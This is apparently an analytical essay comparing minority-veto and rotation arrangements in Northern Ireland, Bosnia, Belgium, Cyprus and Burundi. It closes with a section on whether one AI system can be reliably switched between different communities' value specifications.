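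The Assembly also hadn't sat for three years before 2020, and the parties had promised to use petitions only as a last resort, according to the UK Government's *The Third Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. But they had made a similar promise in 2015, before the seat numbers changed, and The Detail found that ten months later they still hadn't sent the new rules to the Speaker. The loss of the DUP's solo veto probably mattered more than the promise.

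The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* made the change permanent. The 30 signatories can no longer all come from one party. A petition lapses unless 30 members confirm it after 14 days. Members can't use petitions to block sanctions for misconduct or the vote on a bill's general principles. The Speaker and deputies can't sign them.

The Act left other limits to be set in the Assembly's own rules. In January 2026, the Assembly still hadn't written them, according to a statement by the leader of the opposition, the SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026). He was complaining about a petition against a non-binding motion on observer status in the European Union, the kind of petition the reform was supposed to prevent.

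A more serious case followed in November 2026, over a Sinn Féin bill that would have required the education department to plan for Irish-language schooling. The DUP organised a petition against it with support from other unionist parties. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that 43 of the 73 members present backed the bill, which fell for lack of cross-community support. The veto followed the new rules, with a two-week delay and more than one party behind it, but a minority was still able to block the bill.

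Whether this was a proper use of the veto depends on the test. The subject would qualify, since most lists of vital interests include language and education. Alex Schwartz, a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, would also ask whether the law would harm the objecting community, and in *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (Slugger O'Toole, 2026) he says the unionists' claim of harm looks strained. Under his proposal, a petition on language or flags would start with a presumption in its favour, which opponents could rebut by showing that the measure did no appreciable harm to another community.

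Someone would have to judge that harm. Schwartz suggests an expedited judicial panel, and CAJ (2023), a human rights organisation in Belfast, suggested that the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission could rule on whether petitions are valid. Either body could stop a party from calling any policy it dislikes a threat to its community, but it would also have to decide what that community's identity requires.

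The petition has another drawback that reform has not addressed. Members who register as "other" count towards the total vote, but a bill doesn't need their consent as a group. Schwartz compared each party's voting power under simple majority and cross-community rules, assuming that parties vote as blocs and that every coalition is equally likely. Under the cross-community rules, the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, lost about 41 percentage points of absolute voting power, and only the DUP gained. Real coalitions aren't equally likely, so these figures measure the effect of the rules and don't predict votes. Alliance has become the third-largest party, however, and its disadvantage has grown.

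Restricting one veto can also push parties towards another. *Petitions of Concern*, a briefing for the Assembly, notes that three ministers can demand a cross-community vote within the executive. The largest unionist and nationalist parties can each bring down the executive by withdrawing from its joint leadership. Sinn Féin did so in 2017 and the DUP in 2022, and both boycotts stopped far more business than any petition. The first left Northern Ireland without a government for three years, and the second lasted two.

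### Bosnia's vital interests

The Dayton agreement gave Bosnia several vetoes alongside its rotating chair. In the presidency, two members can outvote the third, who then has three days to declare the decision destructive of a vital interest of the half of the country that elected them. The decision then goes to legislators from the objecting member's own side, either the parliament of Republika Srpska (the Serb half of the country) or the Bosniak or Croat delegates in the Federation's upper house. If two-thirds of them uphold the objection within ten days, the decision has no effect.

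The objecting member can't block a decision alone, but the people who review the claim belong to the member's own community and often to the same party, so the review restrains an isolated politician more than it restrains the community.

The veto in the national House of Peoples has a more independent review. The House has five delegates from each of the three peoples, and the procedure has four steps:

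1. A majority of one people's delegates declares that a proposed law would destroy a vital interest of that people.
2. The law then needs a majority of the Bosniak, Croat and Serb delegates voting, each counted separately.
3. If a majority of another people's delegates disputes the claim, one delegate from each people joins a commission to settle it.
4. If the commission fails within five days, the case goes to the Constitutional Court.

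The constitution doesn't list vital interests, so delegates can raise any subject, but they may have to defend the claim before judges. McCulloch reports that courts ruled on nine issues between 1996 and 2013. The judges upheld three claims by Bosniaks, on subjects including refugees and places of residence, and one by Croats, on higher education. They rejected more than half of the claims, which suggests the review was not a formality.

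Serbs had less need of this procedure because they had an easier veto. Under a rule called entity voting, two-thirds of the representatives from either half of Bosnia can stop a law without giving a reason. In the lower house, ten of the 14 members from Republika Srpska are enough. McCulloch notes that politicians use this veto more often than the vital-interest one, and suggests this is partly because they must justify a vital-interest claim. Both vetoes exist in the same country under the same hostile politics, so the difference is fairly good evidence that having to give reasons discourages vetoes.

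Bosnia reserves its vetoes for named ethnic groups, which excludes some citizens more completely than Northern Ireland's rules do. Jewish and Roma citizens, and people who reject ethnic labels, have no delegates who could declare their interests vital. North Macedonia avoided naming groups by requiring some laws to win a majority among the representatives of all its minorities, counted together. But ethnic Albanians are by far the largest minority, so smaller minorities can block a law only with Albanian support.

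### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgium's alarm bell procedure, which dates from 1970, lets a minority delay a bill but not block it. If three-quarters of either the Dutch-speaking or the French-speaking members of parliament sign a motion stating that a bill would gravely damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends the bill and sends it to the cabinet. The cabinet has 30 days to recommend a way forward, and parliament then votes on the recommendation or on the bill. A group can use the procedure only once against the same bill, and never against a budget.

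Belgium's cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, even though Dutch speakers are a majority of the population. Ministers need to stay together to govern, so they have a strong reason to compromise. If they can't, the government may fall without the dispute being settled in the minority's favor.

McCulloch counts only two uses of the alarm bell, in 1985 and 2010. The 2010 case concerned an electoral district around Brussels that Dutch-speaking parties wanted to split. Herenda, in a thesis at Central European University, says that the alarm bell led to the fall of a government that year. The order of events suggests otherwise, because the government had already resigned over the same dispute a few days before French-speaking members invoked it. The procedure did not solve the crisis either. Parliament dissolved soon afterwards, and the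 parties split the district in 2012 as part of a larger bargain.

An article published by Adalah, a legal centre in Israel, calls the alarm bell a "soft veto" and explains why Belgians can manage with one. The language communities run their own schools and cultural policy, so the central parliament seldom decides the issues that matter most to them. Belgium also requires a majority in each language group, and two-thirds of all votes, for laws that change how the communities share power. French speakers therefore have a hard veto over those laws and need the alarm bell only for other laws.

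### Cyprus before 1963

Cyprus became independent in 1960 with guarantees for Turkish Cypriots, who made up about 18% of the population. The president was Greek Cypriot and the vice-president Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Parliament had 35 Greek and 15 Turkish members. Laws on taxes, local government and elections needed a majority of those voting in each group. If everyone voted, eight Turkish members could defeat a law that the other 42 members supported.

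This veto covered only three subjects, including taxation. Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was not giving them the 30% of civil service posts promised by the constitution. Their legislators could not force appointments, so in 1961 they used their separate majority to block tax laws, which left the republic without an agreed income tax.

The two sides also disagreed over local government. The constitution called for separate Greek and Turkish councils in the five largest towns, which Turkish Cypriots wanted but the president, Archbishop Makarios, did not. Neither side could pass a law without the other, and when each tried to act alone, the Supreme Constitutional Court ruled against both. In November 1963, Makarios proposed 13 constitutional changes that would have abolished the vetoes and separate majorities. Fighting began in December, and Turkish Cypriots left the government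 or, by their own account, were driven from it.

McCulloch takes Cyprus as a warning that power-sharing can collapse if the list of protected subjects is too short. The tax dispute gives this some support, because Turkish members used the veto they had to fight over a subject it did not cover. But a longer list wouldn't have helped. The government was breaking its promise by failing to act, so the Turkish members had no decision to veto and needed a court order that the government would obey.

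The veto was only one cause of the breakdown. Many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots had wanted partition, and both sides had armed groups. But a veto over taxes gave a small minority a way to damage the whole state, and gave the majority a reason to get rid of the minority's other protections.

### How the procedures differ

| Veto | Who can trigger it | Subjects | Who reviews it | What happens next |
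|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, presidency | One outvoted member | Decisions of the presidency | Legislators from the member's own side | Two-thirds of them can cancel the decision |
| Bosnia, House of Peoples | Most of one people's delegates | Any | A joint commission, then the Constitutional Court | If the claim stands, the law needs a majority of each people's delegates |
| Northern Ireland, until 2022 | Any 30 members | Any | Nobody, in practice | The vote needs cross-community support |
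| Northern Ireland, since 2022 | 30 members, not all from one party | Most, but not sanctions for misconduct | Nobody, in practice | The same, after 14 days and a second count of supporters |
| Belgium, alarm bell | Three-quarters of a language group | Most bills, but not budgets | A cabinet balanced by language | Parliament votes after a delay of up to 30 days |
| Cyprus, 1960 | Most of either community's members voting | Taxes, local government, elections | Nobody | The law fails |

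The number of subjects a veto covers is a poor guide to how much it will block. Cyprus had the shortest list of subjects and the worst breakdown, while Belgium's alarm bell procedure covers nearly everything and has been used twice in more than 50 years. Many scholars recommend limiting vetoes to matters such as language and culture, but McCulloch objects that nobody can foresee every issue that will matter. She gives the example of a road linking Derry to Dublin, which unionists and nationalists fought over even though such a list would not normally include roads.

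She would rather leave open which subjects a veto can cover, require several parties to trigger one, and make them explain the harm. The Belgian and Bosnian records support most of this. Northern Ireland's parties rarely explained their petitions in terms of vital interests when they didn't have to.

### Do power-sharing rules help democracies survive?

Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, tested power-sharing on a much larger set of countries. They used data on 19 rules in 180 countries and found that the rules tended to occur together in three groups:

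- Inclusive power-sharing guarantees groups a place in joint decisions through grand coalitions, reserved posts and mutual vetoes.
- Dispersive power-sharing moves authority to regions, for example by letting them raise taxes and run schools.
- Constraining power-sharing limits what anyone in office can do, through independent courts, protection of religious freedom and rules that keep the army out of politics.

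The researchers then found that, on average, about 95.1% of democracies between 1975 and 2015 were still democracies five years later. Raising the constraining score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, increased this to 97.5%, which roughly halves the risk of failure. The effect held in poor countries, new democracies and countries with a history of ethnic war. The other two kinds had no significant effect across the whole sample.

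The pattern was different in countries that had emerged from civil war in the previous ten years. Moving from a low to a high score raised a democracy's chance of survival by 8.3% for inclusive rules and 20.9% for constraining rules, but lowered it by 19.7% for dispersive rules. Only two post-war democracies with above-average inclusive scores broke down, Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999.

Inclusive rules may therefore be worth having just after a war but of little use later. In one check, they were harmful in countries with no current or recent civil war. But they seemed to protect against leaders who seize extra power from within, as Azali did in the Comoros, probably because rivals inside the government can see what a leader is doing.

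These results are weaker evidence about vetoes than they first seem. The mutual veto is one of five rules in the inclusive score, so the benefits of reserved seats could mask harm from vetoes, or the reverse. The data also mainly record written constitutional rules, so they would not distinguish strict court review from court review that is ignored. And a democracy can survive while a minority in it loses everything it cares about. Graham and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by measuring institutions five years before the outcome and controlling for income and civil liberties, but countries don't adopt independent courts at random.

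Even so, the findings suggest that a group should not rely on a veto alone. Courts, civil liberties and an army that stays out of politics also protect people who have no veto, including Bosnia's Jews and Roma.

### Horowitz and the consociationalists

The political scientist Donald Horowitz has long argued that consociation requires majorities to give up too much. In *Ethnic Power Sharing* (2014), he points out that minorities want guarantees and majorities want majority rule, so majorities accept a consociation only when they are temporarily weak, and they resent it once they recover. Of the 78 countries he counts with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, about 20 adopted any form of power-sharing in central government. Nine of these arrangements lasted, and he judges that only four to six achieved a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing.

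Horowitz's main complaint about vetoes is that they paralyse government on the questions the groups agreed to settle. The majority then wants to change the arrangement, but the minority can veto that change too, and foreign governments that sponsored the deal often defend it. The Netherlands and Austria abandoned consociation only after their religious and class divisions had faded on their own. Horowitz doubts that ethnic divisions will fade in the same way.

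He prefers arrangements that reward politicians for winning votes outside their own group, such as Nigeria's rule that a president needs support across most of the states. Under such rules, moderates from different groups form a coalition before an election and then govern by majority, so no group needs a veto.

Consociationalists reply that minorities often won't sign a peace agreement without a veto. A group that has just fought a war has little reason to trust that the other side's voters will reward moderation. Horowitz's own account of Malaysia supports this worry. Malay and Chinese parties formed a successful coalition there in the 1950s. But the Malay side later redrew constituencies and changed the terms in its own favour, and the Chinese parties had no veto to stop it.

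Horowitz's critics also think he exaggerates the paralysis. McCulloch argues that Northern Ireland's petitions mostly protected vital interests and never stopped the Assembly from legislating, and that its degree of stability would have been impossible without power-sharing. Horowitz concedes that Northern Ireland and Burundi were largely peaceful under their agreements, but he objects that peace came with governments that could not resolve the underlying disputes.

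Both sides have a good case because they are judging different things. For people coming out of a war, a government that does little may be a great improvement. Twenty years later, their children may care more about schools and hospitals. The results of Graham and colleagues fit this pattern, since inclusive rules helped mainly in the years after a civil war. But nobody has found a reliable way to end a veto once it is no longer needed. South Africa's interim constitution of 1994 gave minorities temporary guarantees, but Horowitz regards this as exceptional because minorities strong enough to demand guarantees rarely agree to an end date.

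Burundi shows the opposite danger. Its 2005 constitution reserved 40% of seats in the lower house for Tutsi, a small minority, and required a two-thirds majority for laws, so Tutsi members voting together could block them. In 2014, Horowitz suggested that the Hutu majority might be tempted to overturn the arrangement. A new constitution in 2018 kept the Tutsi seats but let ordinary laws pass by a simple majority, which took away most of the Tutsi members' power to block legislation.

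### Which vetoes blocked least for the protection they gave?

Belgium's alarm bell blocked the least, but it also gave the least protection by itself. It works because French speakers have self-government and a hard veto over constitutional matters. A minority with neither would get a month's delay and then lose the vote, unless it had enough ministers to use the delay to change the outcome.

Among vetoes that can defeat a law, the one in Bosnia's House of Peoples has the best record. It led to nine court cases in the 17 years up to 2013, and the judges upheld only the claims they found justified. This record makes the design look somewhat better than it is, because Serb politicians could use entity voting instead of the veto. But Bosniaks and Croats won protection on matters as serious as the return of refugees without making every law depend on their consent.

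Northern Ireland's experience suggests that the easiest improvement is to stop one party from triggering a veto alone. The communities kept the same protection, and petitions fell from more than 20 a year to none for two years. The DUP and its allies could still veto the Irish-language bill in 2026, so making vetoes rarer doesn't make each one better justified. That would take an outside review like Bosnia's.

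The Cypriot veto was the worst designed, because it let a minority stop the state from raising money and included no procedure for resolving the deadlock. Belgium exempts budgets from its alarm bell procedure, and a country that wants a veto over spending could at least keep the previous year's taxes in force until the groups agree. But even a well-designed veto could not have given Turkish Cypriots the civil service posts they had been promised.

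## What makes a group accept turns it dislikes?

McGarry and Loizides point out in *Power-sharing in a re-united Cyprus* (2015) that Greek Cypriot leaders agreed to the 1960 constitution only reluctantly and moved quickly to undermine it. Even if leaders sign willingly, their followers may reject the deal, and a whole community may put up with an arrangement it considers unjust. A group considers a rotation legitimate only if its members think the other side is entitled to its turn, even when they dislike what that side does. Suppose a resident of the town's larger community leaves the forum's rules alone during the smaller community's turn because she has no access to the server. She complies, but she might change the rules if someone gave her the password.

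### Why people accept losing an election

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for defeated voters' willingness to accept a result. They often measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with how democracy works in their country. In 1997, Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared answers from eleven European democracies. People who had voted for a governing party were more satisfied than people who hadn't, but the gap was narrower in countries that spread power among several parties than in countries where the winner governs alone.

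*Losers' Consent* (Anderson and four colleagues, 2005) reported that losing repeatedly lowered satisfaction more than losing once. This fits Guinier's reciprocity argument, in which the chance of winning later makes a loss bearable. A rotation should make losses even easier to bear, since each side is due a turn instead of just having a chance to win. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and a dissatisfied voter may still obey the law.

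Burundi shows that a change of government can lead to civil war when the losers have more to fear than one lost election. About 85% of Burundians are Hutu and 14% are Tutsi, and a Tutsi elite had run the country for decades. In June 1993, a mainly Hutu party won about 80% of the seats in parliament. The new president, Melchior Ndadaye, gave ten of his 23 ministries to people from outside his party and chose a Tutsi prime minister. But his government also replaced provincial governors, senior civil servants and school directors, many of them Tutsi. That October, soldiers killed him in a coup attempt, and a civil war followed.

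Vandeginste (2009), in *Power-Sharing, Conflict and Transition in Burundi*, suggests that sharing power more thoroughly would probably have made the election less threatening to the old elite. Nobody can test that, but it is reasonable, because the constitution had no provisions for sharing the army, the courts or provincial posts, and losing those probably worried the old elite more than losing cabinet seats.

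### How much a fair procedure helps

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran experiments with mock legal disputes. Participants thought a hearing was fairer when they could control how their case was presented, even if they lost.

People seem to value speaking only partly because they expect to change the result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a target for a work task. Some students could comment before the experimenter decided on the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who commented too late to change anything still rated it as fairer than did those who had no say.

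People may reject a decision they hate even if they think the procedure was fair. The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues argued in 2019 that earlier research had overestimated how much fair procedures increase acceptance. In a large set of experiments, fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more.

The clarity of a procedure matters too. David Doherty and Jennifer Wolak found in 2012 that people could recognise a clearly fair or unfair procedure whatever they thought of the result, but judged an ambiguous one by their existing views. This is a reason to prefer a published schedule to repeated negotiations about who deserves an extra turn. The town could also let the community out of turn comment on the other's value specification before each handover. That would take little effort and would probably seem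 fairer, but it wouldn't help someone who finds the specification intolerable very much.

### AI decisions that follow other people's values

People seem to judge AI systems in much the same way. In three experiments with 513 participants, Uwe Messer (2025) studied reactions to politically slanted text and images from generative AI. Participants who thought the slant matched their own politics were more willing to rely on the system and to let it do sensitive work, such as moderating social media or approving loans. They also took the match as a sign that the system was objective.

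In a 2020 online experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The decision affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was heavily biased against some demographic groups.

If the town's residents react this way, each handover will make the system seem less objective to one community and more objective to the other, even though both know the schedule.

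A group may be more willing to accept turns it dislikes if it helped design the system. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a charity that passes on donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose who received a donation, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. Participants thought this made the process fairer. The finding may not carry over to turn-taking in divided groups, because the participants all wanted to feed people and the algorithm combined their views instead of following one group's at a time.

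These studies are only indirect evidence about rotation, because none of the participants could expect a turn of their own. They show how people react to a system that favors the other side, but not whether the promise of a later turn would soften that reaction.

### The rotation Cyprus almost agreed on

Cyprus has been split since 1974 between a Greek Cypriot south and a Turkish Cypriot north, and any settlement would need a majority in a separate referendum on each side. In talks that began in September 2008, the Greek Cypriot leader, Demetris Christofias, proposed a presidency in which a Greek Cypriot and a Turkish Cypriot would take turns in office. The Turkish Cypriot would serve for a third of each term, which is less than half but more than Turkish Cypriots' share of the population.

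Christofias combined this with cross-voting, in which each community helps elect the other's member. Greek Cypriots would have 80% of the weight in choosing the Greek Cypriot member and Turkish Cypriots 20%, with the weights reversed for the Turkish Cypriot member. In a run-off, a moderate who won 90% of the other community's votes would need only 40% of her own community's, because 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. A community could therefore get a president whom 60% of its own voters had voted against.

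The Turkish Cypriot leader, Mehmet Ali Talat, accepted the proposal in January 2010. His nationalist rival, Derviş Eroğlu, said it would wipe out the political right. Eroğlu formed a pact with another nationalist party to oppose cross-voting, won the election that April and ended the proposal. It's unclear how much the vote was about rotation, because Talat's party had already fallen to 29% in 2009 over the economy and disappointment with the talks, and Christofias had opposed a joint declaration that might have helped Talat.

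McGarry and Loizides conclude that a system designed to favour moderates will fail wherever moderates aren't firmly in control of both communities. They would instead bring all the large parties into government through a proportional sequential coalition, in which parties take turns choosing ministries:

1. The party with the most seats chooses first.
2. A formula then reduces that party's claim. Under the d'Hondt formula, the party's seats count for a half after its first ministry, a third after its second, and so on.
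3. The party with the largest remaining claim chooses next, until no ministries are left.

In one of McGarry and Loizides's examples, four ethnic parties have 28, 23, 22 and 22 seats, and a non-ethnic party has five. With ten ministries to fill, the ethnic parties get three, three, two and two. The parties take turns only at choosing ministries and then govern together, so nobody waits years for a turn. Northern Ireland has filled most of its ministries this way since the Good Friday Agreement. For Cyprus, McGarry and Loizides suggest a formula more favourable to small parties, plus a joint first minister from each community. Based on past election results, Turkish Cypriots would hold three of ten posts.

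The case that a sequential coalition would be popular rests on election results. The parties that cross-voting threatened had won 59% of the Greek Cypriot vote and 50% of the Turkish Cypriot vote, and all the larger ones would have a place in the coalition. This shows which parties would benefit, but not whether their voters want the arrangement.

### What Cypriots told researchers

Two surveys asked people directly about rotation. Christou, Sözen and colleagues (2011), in *Bridging the Gap in the Inter-communal Negotiations*, interviewed 1,000 people in each community. Interpeace's *Understanding the Public Dimension of the Cyprus Peace Process* (2015) reports an early 2012 survey of 500 people in each. The table shows how many called each proposal unacceptable.

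| Proposal | Survey | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in return for cross-voting | 2011 | 56% | 40% |
| Rotation, with a longer turn for the Greek Cypriot | 2012 | 52% | 64% |
| Cross-voting, with a small weight for the other community | 2012 | 52% | 42% |
| Cabinet decisions need support from ministers of both communities | 2012 | 42% | 36% |
| The three 2012 proposals as one package | 2012 | 51% | 46% |

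Rotation is usually a Turkish Cypriot demand, yet in 2012 more Turkish than Greek Cypriots rejected it. Interpeace suggests that the Turkish Cypriots disliked getting the shorter turn. That is plausible, since far fewer of them objected in 2011, when the question didn't mention unequal turns. But only 46% rejected the 2012 package, which included the same unequal turns, so the rest of a deal may make up for a short turn.

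Leaders and the public also seem to have objected to different things. Eroğlu campaigned against cross-voting, which threatened his party. Two years later, most Turkish Cypriots were at least willing to tolerate cross-voting, but most rejected unequal rotation.

Only 4% of Greek Cypriots and 6% of Turkish Cypriots called the package desirable, while about a third of each community called it tolerable. If a settlement had passed with this level of support, people would have accepted it, but it would have had little legitimacy.

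Interpeace also found that people in both communities were more likely to support the package if they thought rotation would stop one side dominating the other, and less likely if they feared the other side. Greek Cypriots who thought they would be in danger whenever a Turkish Cypriot was president tended to oppose the package.

In a survey, Greek Cypriots who knew more about the talks were more favourable, so Interpeace recommends explaining the package better. This might not work, because people who like compromise may follow the talks more closely. The survey also found that people who knew more held firmer views on the settlement as a whole, both for and against.

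Conjoint experiments, a newer kind of study, suggest that ordinary people care less about these rules than the survey answers imply. Participants judge whole packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure how much each feature matters. *Shaping sustainable peace* (Sudulich, Morgan-Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports conjoint experiments in Cyprus and Northern Ireland. The communities' preferences converged, although the researchers had expected majorities to be less keen on power-sharing than minorities. Power-sharing rules mattered little compared with where the borders would run.

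The two kinds of evidence are compatible. People asked about rotation alone may answer on principle, while a conjoint experiment shows whether they would give up something else to avoid it. Many Cypriots who call rotation unacceptable might therefore still vote for a settlement that included it, if they liked the rest.

Rotation remains a central dispute between the leaders. In September 2026, a senior aide to Turkish Cypriot leader Tufan Erhürman called it an "indispensable component of political equality", according to Cyprus Mail's *Rotating presidency ‘an indispensable component of political equality’* (2026). The next month, Erhürman said he would attend talks with the United Nations if Greek Cypriot leader Nikos Christodoulides accepted rotation unconditionally, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cypriot leader sets rotating presidency as condition for UN talks* reports. Christodoulides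 had already accused him of setting preconditions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides accuses Erhurman of ‘setting preconditions’ on resumption of talks* (2026).

The two men met anyway on 9 November and agreed to open two crossing points, according to Cyprus Mail's *‘An important step’ towards ‘the ultimate goal’, Christodoulides says of tripartite* (2026). The UN Secretary-General has called another meeting for 10 December, as Γαραντζιώτη reports in *Ο ΓΓ του ΟΗΕ συγκαλεί τριμερή για το Κυπριακό στις 10 Δεκεμβρίου* (2026).

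The Turkish Cypriot public seems open to a broader deal. Cyprus Mail's *More than three quarters of Turkish Cypriots support federal solution* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 500 people in which 78.5% would accept a federation with political equality, though almost half of those would only "moderately accept" it. Trust is scarcer, with 41% of Greek Cypriots viewing Erhurman unfavourably and 17% favourably, according to Cyprus Mail's *Poll shows Greek Cypriots remain sceptical of Erhurman* (2026).

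### Who counts as a group

A rotation can satisfy every group it includes and still be illegitimate to the people it leaves out. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for Bosnia's presidency unless they declared themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb. They took Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in December 2009 that the exclusion was unlawful discrimination.

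The judges accepted that the rule had helped to end a brutal war. But they found that it was no longer justified so many years later, and that a country could share power without completely barring some of its citizens from it. By this reasoning, a named-group rule that is lawful as an emergency measure can become unlawful once the emergency passes.

In 2014, the court also found for a woman who refused to declare any ethnic affiliation, and in 2016 for a Bosniak who lived in Republika Srpska, where people can stand only for the Serb seat. Bosnia had still not changed the rule by mid-2025. Reform needs the agreement of parties that owe their position to the current system, and the main Croat parties also want any reform to give Croat voters more control over the Croat seat.

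Election rules could probably remove the ethnic bar and still give each of the three peoples a seat. *Non-discriminatory Rules and Ethnic Representation* (Bochsler, 2012) describes several that would. One uses a geometric mean, which rewards evenly spread support. A candidate with 50% in each of two areas would score 50, while one with 90% and 10% would score 30, although both average 50%. Non-nationalist candidates would have a better chance under such a rule.

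Sequential coalitions also avoid ethnic labels if they allocate ministries purely by party. But the non-ethnic party in McGarry and Loizides's example gets no ministry, because it has only five of the hundred seats. Removing a legal bar doesn't guarantee a small group any power. People with no share in a rotation may turn against it, as Colombia's excluded parties did.

### Burundi's handover and its guarantors

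Burundi later became a test of whether outsiders can help secure a handover that one side has the power to stop. A transitional government took office in November 2001 under the peace process that followed the Arusha agreement of August 2000. Pierre Buyoya, a Tutsi who had twice seized power in coups, was to be president for the first 18 months, and his Hutu vice-president, Domitien Ndayizeye, for the next 18.

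Buyoya handed over on time, on 30 April 2003. Ndayizeye served until elections in August 2005, some months longer than planned.

Outsiders were heavily involved. Neighbouring countries had imposed sanctions after Buyoya's second coup in 1996, and Nelson Mandela had led the final negotiations. South African soldiers protected politicians who returned from exile. An African Union force followed, and then a UN one. Sudan's civilians had no such protection in Khartoum when the army refused to hand over power in 2021.

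The guarantors were probably not the only reason Buyoya's side accepted the handover, because Tutsi officers still dominated Burundi's army in 2003. The Arusha agreement provided for gradual changes to the army's make-up, "in the spirit of reconciliation and trust". Buyoya's side was therefore giving up the presidency but keeping its main protection, at least for a while. With only one such case, we can't tell whether the guarantors or the army mattered more.

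The handover did not end the war, because the two main Hutu rebel movements had neither negotiated nor signed the agreement. One of them, the CNDD-FDD, joined the government in late 2003 in return for ministries and 40% of the army's command posts. The other kept fighting and disarmed only in 2009. After the CNDD-FDD won the 2005 election, it often challenged the Arusha agreement, saying it had not negotiated the deal, though Vandeginste notes that it also appealed to the agreement when that was useful.

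### Consent that depends on pressure

Leaders who cooperate because outsiders make them may stop when the outsiders lose interest. *Conditioned consent* (Schmidt, 2019) compares Bosnia with Northern Ireland. Bosnia's leaders cooperated largely because an international official, the High Representative, could impose sanctions on them. As that official's influence faded, the old hostility returned.

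Northern Ireland's agreement also relied on outside pressure, but it left open whether the region would stay in the United Kingdom. Schmidt argues that leaving this question open made it easier for parties that had opposed the agreement to work within it once they became the largest on their own side. A rotation may have a similar advantage, since neither group has to admit that the other's values are right.

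Surlić and Dabetić (2025), in *Rethinking Power Sharing*, asked experts how far each community in Bosnia, Kosovo and North Macedonia accepts its country's institutions. They surveyed 98 experts in those countries in late 2024, plus 23 in Montenegro for comparison, which makes 121, though their abstract gives a total of 111. On what appears to be a five-point scale, the experts' ratings for Kosovo averaged 4.11 for Albanians and 2.19 for Serbs. Their ratings for Bosnia averaged 2.97 for Bosniaks, 2.80 for Serbs and 2.36 for Croats.

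Each of Bosnia's three peoples has a guaranteed seat, a turn as chair and a veto, so these scores suggest that guarantees alone don't make people content with a system. Croats had the lowest score, and their seat has often gone to a candidate elected mostly by Bosniaks. But the scores are experts' impressions, and the experts in North Macedonia were more pessimistic about lasting peace than the public there.

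The experts disagreed about international involvement. About 40% in Kosovo and North Macedonia thought a significant amount was still necessary, while a third in Bosnia wanted little or none. Majorities in all three countries thought dealings between foreign and local politicians had led these politicians to bypass official institutions.

A guarantor also needs both sides' trust, which may be hard to get. In the 2011 Cyprus survey, 85% of Turkish Cypriots supported Turkey as a guarantor and 85% of Greek Cypriots opposed it. The European Union had the support of 79% of Greek Cypriots but only 32% of Turkish Cypriots. Rivals who can't agree on a guarantor may still be able to agree on what should happen when someone breaks the rules. In the survey, 57% of Greek Cypriots and 83% of Turkish Cypriots liked the idea of agreeing guidelines in advance on who should respond to each problem in carrying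 out a settlement. EU incentives and penalties appealed to 78% of Greek Cypriots and 68% of Turkish Cypriots.

### The conditions for acceptance

| A group is more likely to accept the other side's turns if... | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| it doesn't lose every time | Strong | Surveys of election losers |
| it can live with what the other side does | Strong | Experiments in which outcomes mattered more than procedures |
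| it has a say beforehand | Strong for seeing the process as fair, weak for accepting a serious loss | Experiments on procedure |
| the rules leave little to argue about | Weak | Experiments on ambiguous procedures, Cypriot support for guidelines |
| everyone who could wreck the deal helped to make it | Weak | Burundi's rebels |
| a guarantor that both sides trust stays involved | Weak | Burundi's handover, Bosnia's decline |
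| its turns are as long as the other side's | Weak | One survey in Cyprus |
| people outside the named groups can also hold power | Strong as a legal requirement in Europe, weak as a cause of acceptance | Sejdić and Finci, Colombia |

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. A rotation ensures that no group loses every time, but groups need that assurance most when they find each other's policies hardest to accept.

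## Can one AI system be switched reliably from one set of values to another?

A turn is worth having only if the system behaves differently once it begins. Suppose the town's smaller community holds 40% of the turns. During those turns, the system follows that community's specification in 80% of contested yes-or-no decisions. During the larger community's turns, it follows the larger community's specification in 95% of them. The smaller community then gets its way in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 35%, of contested decisions. That is an eighth less than its 40% share of the turns, even though every handover took place on time.

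Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can take a given perspective and reflect it faithfully in its answers. The town could try to achieve this by giving the model new instructions, training a separate model for each community, or using reward models that weigh the same considerations differently.

| Method | What the operator swaps | Main cost | What may survive a handover |
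|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | A page of text | Very little | The model's own leanings, and any notes or past decisions it can look up |
| Separate fine-tuned models | The whole model | Training and testing two models, and repeating this for each new base model | Whatever both models inherit from their common base |
| Weighted reward models | The weights that score candidate decisions | One large survey, a few answers from each later participant, and several drafts per decision | The main model's habits when it drafts candidates |

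### How far instructions move a model

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models in May 2026 by putting a description of a political outlook, 70 to 250 words long, into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator sets. The twelve outlooks were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each at three strengths. Every model answered 70 questions on a five-point scale of agreement, ten times under each outlook and ten times with none.

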